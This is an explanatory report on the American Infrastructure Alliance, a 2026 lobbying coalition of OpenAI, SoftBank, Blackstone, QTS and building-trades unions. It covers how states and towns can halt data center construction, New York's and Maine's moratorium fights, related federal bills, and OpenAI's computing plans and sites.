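# The American Infrastructure Alliance, the data center lobbying group backed by OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank

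## What was announced and what the dispute is about

The American Infrastructure Alliance is a US coalition of AI companies, investors and construction unions. It wants state and local officials to keep approving data centers, buildings full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. The alliance launched on 28 September 2026. Nichols (2026) broke the news that morning in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, and the alliance issued a press release from Washington in the evening. The launch is often dated to October because Cawley (2026) covered it for the technology site TechRadar on 2 October, in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*. According to Cawley's headline, the group's first job is to stop states from blocking AI data centers.

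The alliance has four corporate members: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; SoftBank Group, a Japanese technology investor; Blackstone, an investment firm with large real estate holdings; and QTS, a data center operator. Blackstone owns QTS, so the corporate side amounts to three owners. Amazon, Google and Meta are not members, although Moore (2026) notes in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that all three have projects in Ohio, where the alliance is starting work. The other members are five unions: the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the United Association of Union Plumbers and Pipefitters (UA), the International Association of Iron Workers, the sheet metal and transportation workers' union SMART, and the insulators' union HFIAW. Broadly, the companies need places to build data centers, and the unions want the construction work.

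The first campaigns will run in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. The alliance hopes to agree on "standards and guardrails" with officials there in 2027, after the midterm elections. The standards would be conditions that a data center must meet, for example on electricity costs, water or jobs. Nichols describes the effort as a first investment in a longer fight that is likely to run through the 2027 legislative sessions and into the 2028 presidential campaign.

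The alliance and the reporters who cover it describe its purpose differently. In its press release, the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) described itself as the first nationwide partnership of labor and business for "responsible" growth in data centers. Tag Greason, co-chief executive of QTS, said that such growth "requires clear expectations for everyone involved". A month later, Bomey (2026) wrote in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the trade unions had joined OpenAI and Blackstone "to fight moratoriums on data center construction". A moratorium is a temporary halt on approving or building something, usually while officials write rules for it.

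Both accounts describe the same exchange. According to Nichols, the alliance would help officials write standards and hopes to prevent moratoriums in return. The press release starts with the standards the industry would accept, while Cawley and Bomey start with the moratoriums it hopes to avoid. Members are open about this goal. Kenneth Cooper, the IBEW's international president, said at the launch that "blanket bans on necessary infrastructure projects would set back our economy".

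Moratoriums are usually meant to give officials time to write standards, so the two don't inherently conflict. The alliance is in effect proposing to write the rules while construction continues. That could save a year or more for a developer with land under contract and chips on order. It would also give officials less leverage, because developers who would need the rules finished during a halt could instead build under the old ones while talks continue. Any exchange of standards for no moratorium would be loose, since a legislature could pass strict standards and keep its power to impose a moratorium later, and the alliance's members can't make promises for developers who haven't joined.

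Some officials were already trying to halt data center construction by the time the alliance appeared. According to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, state lawmakers introduced more than 300 bills in 2026 to rein in data centers and proposed bans on new construction in 11 states. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill to pause all new construction nationwide until AI safeguards are in place. Two governors in the alliance's seven states had also begun restricting an industry they once courted. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, halted approvals for new data centers in early August and said a few weeks later that the companies had "dug their own grave". Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025 but signed an order tightening the rules in August 2026.

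### What is public about the organization

Little is publicly known about the alliance's funding and organization. Nichols describes the budget only as "multimillion-dollar", which could mean a few million dollars or tens of millions. Neither Nichols nor Bomey gives the alliance's legal form, names any of its officers or explains how the backers divide the cost. Everyone Nichols quotes about the launch holds a post at QTS or one of the unions. No lobbying registration in the alliance's name has been found.

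The alliance's legal form determines how much the public can learn about its funding. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the US tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and generally need not name its donors publicly. Much the same is true of a trade association. A super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, must report who funds it. Until the alliance's form is known, outsiders cannot tell whether its filings will show what OpenAI or Blackstone paid. It is also unclear whether every backer has paid. Nichols says the unions' contribution is to mobilize their members to help convince officials that companies can build data centers responsibly.

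If the alliance is a nonprofit that uses the calendar year as its tax year, its first annual return would be due in May 2027, and a routine extension would move the deadline to November. By then most of the seven legislatures will have ended their sessions for the year.

The missing lobbying registration has limited significance. The federal register covers people who lobby Congress and federal agencies, and it includes the Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association. The alliance is targeting state and local officials, and each state keeps its own register with its own thresholds for who must sign up. The alliance's backers could also send lobbyists they already employ, who would appear under OpenAI's name or the IBEW's.

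### Lobbying, issue advertising and election spending

The data center industry spends money on politics in several ways, which news coverage tends to conflate. One is lobbying, which means contacting officials, sometimes just one committee chair, to influence a law, rule or decision. *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026) counted more than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups that lobbied on data centers at the federal level between April and June 2026, over twice as many as a year earlier.

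Issue advertising tries to change what the public thinks about a policy without asking people to vote for or against anyone. The Data Center Coalition does this through state groups with names like Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. Moore found that the groups' ads in five states had drawn nearly 54 million views on YouTube. OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026) reports that another of these groups, Oregon Connects, registered with its state as a "social welfare organization that promotes data centers". "Social welfare organization" is the tax code's phrase for a 501(c)(4). Build American AI, also a 501(c)(4), had about $50 million in cash when it announced a campaign of advertising, research and grassroots work beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground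 states* (2026).

Some election spending goes directly to candidates. In *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center donors*, Mahajan and Goldenstein (2026) traced about $5 million of the Texas governor's $9 million to donors who develop, own or operate data centers, and the rest to people and groups with indirect financial ties to them. Other money goes to outside groups that campaign independently for or against candidates. According to Moore, Leading the Future, a super PAC allied with Build American AI, had spent more than $28 million through its affiliates on races for Congress by early September.

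The alliance is mainly a lobbying group. Nichols says explicitly that its founders did not build it to run large numbers of broadcast ads in congressional races before the midterms. It does buy advertising, though, and one of its Texas ads appeals to Abbott by name. An ad that asks the public to help persuade an official is often called grassroots lobbying, and it falls somewhere between a private meeting and an ordinary issue ad.

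The alliance stays out of elections, but not everyone connected with it does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund the Build American AI network, which is setting up a second super PAC, Building the Future, to support state as well as federal candidates. An Ohio official could therefore receive an offer of cooperation from the alliance while an OpenAI executive's money is being spent on the state's elections. Weeks before the alliance launched, QTS also founded Infrastructure for America with three other developers, Compass, Digital Realty and Vantage, to "shape the public conversation" about data centers, according to CoStar News' *Developers, tech billionaires seek to turn tide of data center resistance* (2026).

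### What a data center is, and why people fight over it

A data center holds racks of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat. Many sites remove that heat by evaporating water, so a building that uses a lot of power may also need a lot of water. Neighbors complain about the noise from fans, chillers and backup generators. According to NAIOP, the commercial real estate association, the equipment for training and running AI models uses more energy and water than ordinary cloud computing does.

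A data center's power use is usually measured in megawatts, or millions of watts. ANSI's *Making AI Data Centers More Sustainable* reports that a single AI data center can use as much electricity as up to 100,000 households. An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 homes use roughly 120 megawatts. The largest projects exceed that. ANSI estimates that data centers used between 4% and 7% of all U.S. electricity in 2025.

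The United States has more than 3,000 operating data centers and about 1,500 in development, according to a Pew Research Center count cited by the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. Texas alone expects hundreds, according to *Hundreds of data centers are coming to Texas* (Martinez and Méndez, June 2026). CoStar News reports that Gallup found 71% of Americans oppose building data centers in their own communities, and that voters in both parties have voiced opposition.

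The complaint about electricity bills is the most complicated. A regulated utility builds power plants and lines, and the state utility commission lets it recover the cost from its customers, known as ratepayers. If a data center pays less than the utility spent to serve it, the other ratepayers make up the difference. The industry denies that this happens, and the Data Center Coalition's state groups run ads saying that "data centers are paying their own energy costs". Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Moore that in most cases before regulators the cost of new power plants was not covered, and that some transmission agreements "push costs to all consumers".

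Some of this disagreement is about what counts as an energy cost. A data center can pay for every kilowatt-hour it uses and still leave other customers with part of the bill for a plant the utility built to serve it. OPB reported that Oregon's lawmakers and regulators demanded that utilities put data centers in a separate customer class to keep the centers' costs out of household rates.

Water use varies widely between sites. According to ANSI, one AI data center can use up to 5 million gallons a day, about as much as 16,000 American homes, but this maximum doesn't show how much a typical one uses. A campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Saline Township, Michigan, covers 250 acres and will cost $16 billion, according to Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*. Stargate is OpenAI's data center building program.

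The dispute also involves tax breaks. Indiana, one of the alliance's seven states, passed a law in 2019 that exempts data centers from sales tax on materials and equipment for up to fifty years, and from sales tax on the energy they buy, according to Tech Policy Press. OPB found that low power prices, property tax incentives and the lack of a sales tax in Oregon together save the companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Such tax breaks complicate the industry's argument that data centers bring in tax revenue, one of its main selling points. A data center can be the largest taxpayer in a rural county and still pay far less than it would without the exemptions. Whether the county benefits overall depends on the terms it agreed to.

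The unions care about jobs, and construction provides many of them. The Michigan campus will employ around 700 union tradespeople under a project labor agreement, a contract that sets working terms for the whole site. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses about five person-years of labor for each megawatt of new capacity, and some 1,800 hours of electricians' work for each megawatt of AI capacity. At those rates, a 120-megawatt data center would take about 600 person-years of work, more than 100 of them by electricians. Most of that work ends when the building opens. Unlike a town, which has only the one building, a construction union can move its members to the next site, so it has reason to care about all the projects in a state.

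Union leaders and technology companies both make the remaining argument, that the United States is in a race with China for the lead in AI and must keep building. Fortune (2026) found the building trades repeating it in communities and legislatures. President Trump has said that China "could not be happier" to see American towns turn data centers away. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) shares the worry about losing the lead, but holds policymakers and technology leaders responsible for winning public support.

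If data centers do help secure a lead over China, the whole country would benefit, but the noise, the water demand and any rise in power prices affect the area around each site. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose administration favors the build-out, said in September that the builders had done a "horrendous job of explaining themselves to the American people" and would have to convince the public that the benefits will not all go to a small group.

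## How states and towns can stop a data center

A large data center needs permission from several bodies, and nearly all of them can delay it even where they can't refuse it. A developer usually takes an option on the land and then pursues zoning approval, a grid connection and environmental permits at the same time, because each can take a year or more. Because no single office is responsible for the whole project, opponents who lose before a town board can try again at the state environmental agency. A developer who wins at both may still wait years for power.

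### The approvals a project needs

In most of the country, the town, city or county decides how land can be used. Where the zoning code allows data centers on the site, planning staff must approve any plan that meets the code, which lawyers call a ministerial approval. Otherwise, the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit. These approvals are discretionary, so the local board can refuse them or attach conditions on noise, building height or water. A town can make approval harder by rewriting its code. Mason, a small city south of Lansing, Michigan, approved an ordinance allowing data center construction in February 2026 and had repealed it by mid-May, according to S&P Global (2026). Some local governments can't do this, such as Texas counties, which generally have no power to zone land.

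Getting power is often the slowest step. The developer applies to the local utility, which checks with the regional grid operator whether existing lines and power plants can carry the load. Utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their territory, so they seldom refuse. But they can offer a connection date several years away and a large bill for new substations, and the state utility commission may then want to review the contract. In New York, data center requests in the grid operator's queue came to nearly 12 gigawatts (12,000 MW) in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). More than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, so much of it will probably never be built.

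States issue most of the environmental permits a data center needs. Developers need air permits for diesel backup generators and for the gas-fired power plants that some sites have, and state agencies usually issue these under the federal Clean Air Act. Cooling systems may require permission to draw or discharge water, and construction can require stormwater and wetlands permits. A federal agency gets involved only if the project needs something from it, such as federal land or a permit to fill certain wetlands. Federal review can be very slow. The trade site TechInformed cites a White House review which found that full environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average, and a quarter took more than six.

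A data center can legally be built without tax breaks, but its finances may depend on them. According to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), New York law exempts data center equipment from sales tax, so officials don't decide project by project. Local industrial development agencies there have also granted property tax abatements to large data centers, and an agency can turn down requests for these. Scott cites a count of 36 states with subsidies specifically for data centers, only 11 of which disclose which companies receive them.

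### The tools for blocking one

The fastest way to stop projects across a whole state is a governor's order. It can take effect as soon as the governor signs it, without a hearing or a vote, and it lasts until it expires or the governor or a successor revokes it. But governors can generally give orders only to state agencies, so a project that needs nothing from those agencies can continue. An order also can't change the tax code.

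Governors usually order a permit freeze, in which an agency stops processing one type of application. The freeze doesn't affect anyone who already holds the permit or doesn't need it. A state can also freeze other steps. Texas stopped new grid connections pending an audit at ERCOT, the state's grid operator, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). That affects nearly every large project, since few can run without the grid.

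A statute takes longer but can do more. Many legislatures sit for only part of the year, and a bill has to pass both chambers (Nebraska has only one) and survive a possible veto. A statute can cover utility rates, taxes and local permits as well as state permits, and a new governor can't cancel it alone. Lawmakers choose how long a pause lasts, and the bills that passed in New York and Maine set 12 and 18 months. Legislatures often spare projects that have already broken ground, partly out of fairness and partly to avoid lawsuits.

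Most enacted moratoriums are local. A town board can adopt one within weeks, typically for six months to two years, and can often extend it. Gibraltar, a city south of Detroit, imposed a one-year moratorium on 9 March 2026, while the developer Raeden was proposing a 100 MW data center at a former steel plant there, S&P Global reports. A Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July. A local moratorium applies only within the town, so a developer who isn't tied to the site can try the next town, though this gets harder as more towns act. McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local governments with outright bans or restrictions by August 2026, and estimated that the projects they had blocked or delayed were worth $64 billion. That figure includes projects that are only delayed, so it overstates what the towns have prevented.

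Voters can also stop a data center by ballot measure where state law allows it. A ballot measure is slower than a board vote because petitioners have to gather signatures and wait for an election. It is also harder to undo, because a council that later wants the data center may have to go back to the voters. In some places residents can use a referendum to reverse a single rezoning. *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers* (Brown, 2026) reports that dozens of data center moratoriums passed around the country on 3 November. Statewide measures are rarer. Of the alliance's seven states, only Ohio allows citizens to put a proposed state law on the ballot by petition.

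Repealing a tax exemption can make a state much less attractive to developers without banning data centers. Chips and servers make up a large share of a data center's cost, and the owner replaces them every few years. On $10 billion of equipment, New York's 4% state sales tax alone would come to $400 million. The change needs a statute and often applies only to new projects. Scott reports that Iowa in 2025 limited its previously indefinite sales tax exemption to 10 or 15 years for new data centers, and that Minnesota ended its exemption for electricity but kept the one for computers. A developer who can choose between states will compare these terms, but one who needs to be near a particular city or power line may pay the tax.

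### New York's bill and the governor's order

New York lawmakers passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would impose a one-year data center moratorium, on 4 June 2026, in the final hours of their session. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the votes as 102 to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives the Senate vote as 43 to 17. Advocates had asked for a three-year ban, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie described the one-year version as a compromise, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

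For one year, the New York bill would stop the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing new approvals to data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Renewals, modifications and reissued permits would be exempt, as would any project that has started construction by the date the law takes effect, according to TechInformed. The department would have to prepare a report on the environmental impact of data centers (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026).

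Much of the bill would still apply after the moratorium ends. WAMC reports that data centers would eventually have to run mostly on renewable energy and that their owners would have to fund projects that benefit the surrounding community. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the sponsor's own announcement, also lists labor protections and new rate classes for electricity and water. The alliance calls conditions of this sort standards, and New York's legislature voted for them in the same bill as the moratorium.

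Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, didn't sign the bill. Her office called it complex and said it needed more work, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). On 14 July she instead issued Executive Order No. 62, which imposed the country's first statewide moratorium.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), Hochul told the DEC to hold back only certain discretionary environmental approvals, and only for data centers that use, or are able to use, 50 MW or more, roughly the average demand of 42,000 American homes. Because the threshold includes what a data center is able to use, a developer can't avoid the pause by promising to run a large building at half power. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.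 The order also exempts local government permits, so a data center of any size can go ahead if it needs only zoning and building approval. Few very large projects are likely to need only local approval, given their generators and cooling water, but some may.

Scott cites an industry forecast that the average American data center will grow from 40 MW in 2025 to 60 MW by 2028. The bill's 20 MW threshold would cover an average data center today, but the order's 50 MW threshold would not. A developer could also avoid the order by planning a 49 MW building. The order is stricter in another respect. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, point out that it covers the expansion of existing data centers as well as new ones, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that it may affect any project whose state approvals were still pending or incomplete on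 14 July.

Sources differ on how long the pause lasts. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) and most other reports give a limit of one year, which would end the pause by 14 July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers read the order as lasting until the state's Department of Public Service finishes a "generic environmental impact statement", and they found no deadline for that. A generic statement examines a whole class of projects at once, so officials don't have to start from scratch with each application. This one has to cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise and the effect on disadvantaged communities. That's a lot to finish in a year, so the pause could last longer if the lawyers are right, which would matter to developers with loans to repay.

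The Department of Public Service also has a proceeding on how large users connect to the grid. It must hold a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and publish a white paper with a full proposal by 12 February 2027. According to Brown (2026), in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*, the proceeding is meant to make data centers "either pay more for their energy or supply their own". Hochul also plans to seek legislation on tax incentives and grid costs in the 2027 session. She needs lawmakers to change the sales tax exemption that Scott describes, because it is part of state tax law.

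It's hard to say how much construction the order has stopped. The 12 gigawatts in the queue is an upper limit on what developers had asked for, and includes projects that would have failed anyway. The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, which is less than the cost of the single campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan. ABC News observed that New York had not yet attracted the biggest hyperscale data centers. The state had 134 data centers in February 2026 by the count Scott uses, against 570 in Virginia and 407 in Texas, and more than 50 of New York's were near New York City. Hochul therefore gave up less than the governor of Texas or Ohio would with the same order.

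Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Long and Webb (2026), in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, that developers feared "the precedent" more than losing New York itself. He said that if a state that large can pause permits, developers have to assume it could happen anywhere. The alliance launched less than eleven weeks later.

Hochul had still not acted on the June bill at the beginning of December 2026. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) had listed it on 2 September among the measures awaiting her decision, and Hochul said then that prioritizing bills was a long process. The legislature had passed more than 750 bills that session, and in New York it sends them to the governor in batches until the end of the year. Supporters rallied for the bill on 2 December with its sponsor, Senator Gonzalez, and *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data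 Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) described it as still making its way to the governor's desk. If Hochul signs it, the threshold falls to 20 MW and a new one-year pause begins, so the halt would run past the summer of 2027. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that lawmakers amend it afterward, which would be one way to address her office's objections. If she vetoes it, her own order stays in place.

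### Maine's veto

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on new data centers. In April 2026, its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centers above 20 MW, during which a council would study their effect on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill, and the legislature failed to override the veto.

The disagreement was over a proposed data center in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. The bill would have blocked the project. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, reports that Mills vetoed the bill after lawmakers declined to exempt the Jay redevelopment. This suggests that she objected to the missing exemption more than to the pause. Maine had only eight data centers in Scott's table, so apart from the Jay project, most of what the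 bill would have stopped was hypothetical.

Maine has no moratorium on data centers, but the state eliminated its tax incentives for them and set up an advisory council to draft statewide recommendations. Companies that build there will pay more tax and may face new rules after the council reports.

Mills could name a town that would lose a project, while Hochul was running for reelection amid anger over utility bills, in a state with few very large data centers. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, opposed the statewide moratorium and wanted local governments to make their own deals. Maine is the more encouraging case for the alliance, because a specific project in a place that needed jobs was enough to defeat a bill with majorities in both chambers. But it is a single case, and it depended on a governor who was willing to use the veto.

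### How many states have considered a ban

Published counts of states with proposed moratoriums range from six to 15, mainly because they come from different months. *VT Data Center Overview*, a set of slides for Vermont lawmakers by McWard (2026), gives the lowest count, which is from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a group that tracks bills for the legislatures. The figure of 11, which E&E News has also reported, matches a list that the watchdog group Good Jobs First compiled for Stateline's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* in early March. That list includes two of the alliance's seven states, Georgia and South Carolina, but it was soon out of date because it omits Maine, whose legislature passed a moratorium the following month.

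Later counts are mostly 14 or 15. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) counted 14 states in June. Long and Webb cite NCSL, as does Data Center Watch a few days later, but their totals differ, probably because Data Center Watch used an earlier version of NCSL's list. The American Subcontractors Association's *Data Centers* (2026) counts 15 using a looser definition.

| Date in 2026 | States | Source | What it counts |
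|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 6 | NCSL, in McWard | Bills to temporarily prohibit all new data centers |
| 6 March | At least 11 | Good Jobs First, in Stateline | Bills introduced this session for a temporary ban, some with no end date |
| June | 14 | Rockefeller Institute | States that "have considered or are considering" a moratorium |
| 15 July | 15 | NCSL, in Long and Webb | Bills that would impose a moratorium |
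| 20 July | 14 | NCSL, in Data Center Watch | Bills restricting new data center development |
| August | At least 15 | McGuireWoods | Moratorium bills introduced |
| Late summer | 15 | American Subcontractors Association | Moratoriums or "significant restrictions" considered |

The best figure for proposed statewide moratoriums is 15. That count, from NCSL, covers the 2025–26 session, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature (2026), so it may include a few bills from 2025. These numbers are a poor measure of support, because one lawmaker with no allies can introduce a bill. Long and Webb found that by mid-July only Maine's and New York's bills had reached the governor, and neither governor had signed.

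Other data center bills have done much better. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate YTD26 state-level legislative* (2026) counted around 200 in 46 states as most of the year's sessions were ending, and 16 states had already enacted a total of 30 laws. The more familiar total of over 300 bills probably reflects a later date or a broader definition. Not all of the 30 laws restrict the industry, but legislatures have been much more willing to regulate data centers than to halt them. That supports the alliance's argument that a moratorium isn't necessary, but it also means that states can write standards without the alliance.

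### What could limit these powers

Developers can challenge a moratorium in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers list several open questions about New York's order, including whether a governor may suspend permit processing and whether Hochul in effect created regulations without following the formal process. They also ask whether some developers have a vested right to finish their projects under the old rules. In New York, a developer generally gains that right by doing substantial work under a valid permit. A developer who has only bought land and filed applications has a much weaker claim.

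Developers have only limited protection under the US Constitution. In a 2002 case about a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court ruled that a temporary moratorium isn't automatically a taking of property that the government must pay for. Courts look at the circumstances, including the length of the delay and the reasons for it. A town that pauses building for a year while it studies the issue is therefore fairly safe from a takings claim, while one that keeps renewing a moratorium without writing any rules takes more of a risk. A lawsuit can also take longer than a one-year moratorium, which gives many developers reason to wait or build elsewhere.

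Towns face a more direct threat from their own state legislatures. Local governments have only the powers that state law or the state constitution gives them, and in most states the legislature can take back control over a particular land use. Michigan did this in 2023, when it let developers of large wind and solar farms seek approval from the state utility commission if local rules were too restrictive. A similar law for data centers could end many town moratoriums at once. But it would be unpopular with the residents who asked for the moratoriums, and rural legislators of both parties tend to defend local control.

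Congress could override the states in either direction. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, S. 4214 in the Senate, would pause construction nationwide, even where a state wanted to build. Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey moderate who leads the Democrats on the House energy committee, came out in support of a federal moratorium in June 2026. Sanders told Politico in July that people had dismissed the idea as radical only months earlier. But Long and Webb found that it had yet to win broad support among congressional Democrats. Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Most Republicans preferred the voluntary pledges technology companies signed at the White House in March to build, bring or buy their own power. Nancy Mace of South Carolina was one of the few Republicans to break with the party,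 supporting a pause in her own state. President Trump has mocked towns that turn data centers away, so a national pause has little chance of becoming law while he is in office.

Several other federal bills would make building easier. The Protect American AI Act (U.S. Congress, *H.R. 8037*, 2026), introduced in March, would keep a data center's permits in force while opponents challenge its environmental review in court (Davidson, *House Judiciary sets vote on data center lawsuit bill*, 2026). The House Judiciary Committee postponed its vote two days after the bill was introduced (Bloomberg Government, *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel*, 2026). Broader bills would speed up federal reviews of all kinds. *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress* (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, 2026) compares three of them, including the SPEED Act, which would change both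 the reviews and the rules for suing over them. TechInformed reports that the House-passed text would give opponents 150 days to file a claim. These bills concern federal reviews, which many data centers on private land don't need.

In September the House also passed a bill about data centers' energy costs. It would direct states to consider adopting federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Congress has used this approach since a 1978 energy law that requires state utility commissions to examine a federal standard but lets them decline it. Both of the bill's lead backers were in competitive races.

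The bill that got furthest is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026, or BAAJA. Democrats Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse and Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee introduced it in the Senate in September. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November, with 15 Democrats in favor and two Republicans against. Congress had approved it by 1 December, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026), but it still needed the president's signature.

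BAAJA eases federal rules for power and infrastructure projects. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) describes new exemptions from detailed federal environmental review for putting better wires on transmission lines and upgrading existing gas pipelines. The bill also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Heinrich's office says this could raise about $55 billion for transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than current policy would. States could use the revenue to lower other customers' rates. Supporters can therefore present the bill as a way to make the industry pay, while Brown of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argues it would benefit AI data centers.

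None of those provisions would cancel a state or local moratorium. A federal law overrides a state law where Congress says so or where the two conflict. An easier federal review of a pipeline doesn't conflict with a town's zoning code or with New York's freeze on its own permits. The part on grid costs is most likely to cause friction, because federal regulators would be setting terms in an area where state utility commissions also make decisions. If BAAJA works as its sponsors intend, developers will wait less for power, and refusals by town boards and state agencies will account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

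## The companies and unions behind the alliance

A halt in data center construction would hurt each of the alliance's backers differently. OpenAI would run short of the computing capacity it plans to rent. SoftBank, which is building some of that capacity and owns part of OpenAI, could lose money it has already invested. Blackstone would lose future projects, though its existing data centers might become more valuable. The unions would lose some of the work that has driven their recent growth.

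### OpenAI

OpenAI's forecast of its computing costs rose during 2026. In February it told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put the cost of computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautions that part of the increase may come from a broader definition. Both figures are projections, not amounts OpenAI has contracted to pay.

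The July presentation also projects revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. OpenAI can't earn that without many more data centers, because every ChatGPT answer uses chip time. Even with that growth, the company expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in over the five years. It therefore depends on investors who believe in the growth, and a long halt to new data centers in several large states would give them reason to doubt it.

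OpenAI owns little of what it uses. In June 2026 it had no debt and only $46 million of quarterly capital spending (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). Other companies borrow the money, construct the buildings and in some cases buy the chips, and OpenAI pays to use them.

Stargate began on a smaller scale, as a joint venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House in January 2025. It would invest $100 billion, and possibly $500 billion by the end of President Trump's second term. Construction Dive reported at the time that the plan included ten data centers, one already under construction in Abilene, Texas, and that ten more would follow. OpenAI has since arranged sites in several other states, with a different mix of partners at each.

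The largest is in southern Ohio, at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, where the federal government once enriched uranium. OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease there in August 2026. The lease covers about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, ten times what OpenAI expects to have running there in 2028, and construction would continue through 2032. OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, so if Ohio stopped construction in 2027, the company would apparently owe no rent on the unfinished buildings. But it would have to find that capacity elsewhere, competing with every other developer the halt displaced.

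In return, OpenAI and its landlord have offered Ohio contributions that OpenAI values at more than $160 million. About half is $84 million in credits for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing tool, at $100 for each of roughly 844,000 eligible students. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value if students don't use them all, and they introduce students to a product they may later pay for. The other half is two $40 million commitments to the local community.

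OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia and trying to avoid the opposition other projects have met, according to Collins's *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (2026). The site is an industrial park of about 2,600 acres in Effingham County, near Savannah. The land is already zoned for industrial use, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *OpenAI намерена построить 3,2-ГВт ИИ ЦОД Project Camelia в Джорджии* (2026), so the project could avoid a rezoning fight. OpenAI has also contracted with Georgia Power for the electricity.

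Texas shows how much the timing of a permit can matter. Vantage Data Centers is building the Stargate Frontier campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, and VoltaGrid will power it with on-site gas engines. VoltaGrid's first permit covered less than half of the electricity the campus needs. Texas then stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months. On 19 November 2026, days after approvals resumed, VoltaGrid received a new permit for 620 engines, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election for governor and takes office on 19 January, had promised to pause all data center permits until the state has new guardrails. She has since said that she can't stop data centers that already have permits.

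OpenAI also has large sites outside the alliance's seven states. Besides the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, another is under construction in New Mexico, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

| Site | In an alliance state? | Planned size | Who builds or supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pike County, Ohio | Yes | About 8 GW of computing equipment | SB Energy, owned by SoftBank |
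| Effingham County, Georgia | Yes | 3.2 GW of contracted power | Georgia Power supplies the electricity |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Yes | 2.6 GW of permitted gas engines | Vantage, with power from VoltaGrid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | No | $16 billion campus | Built with Oracle |
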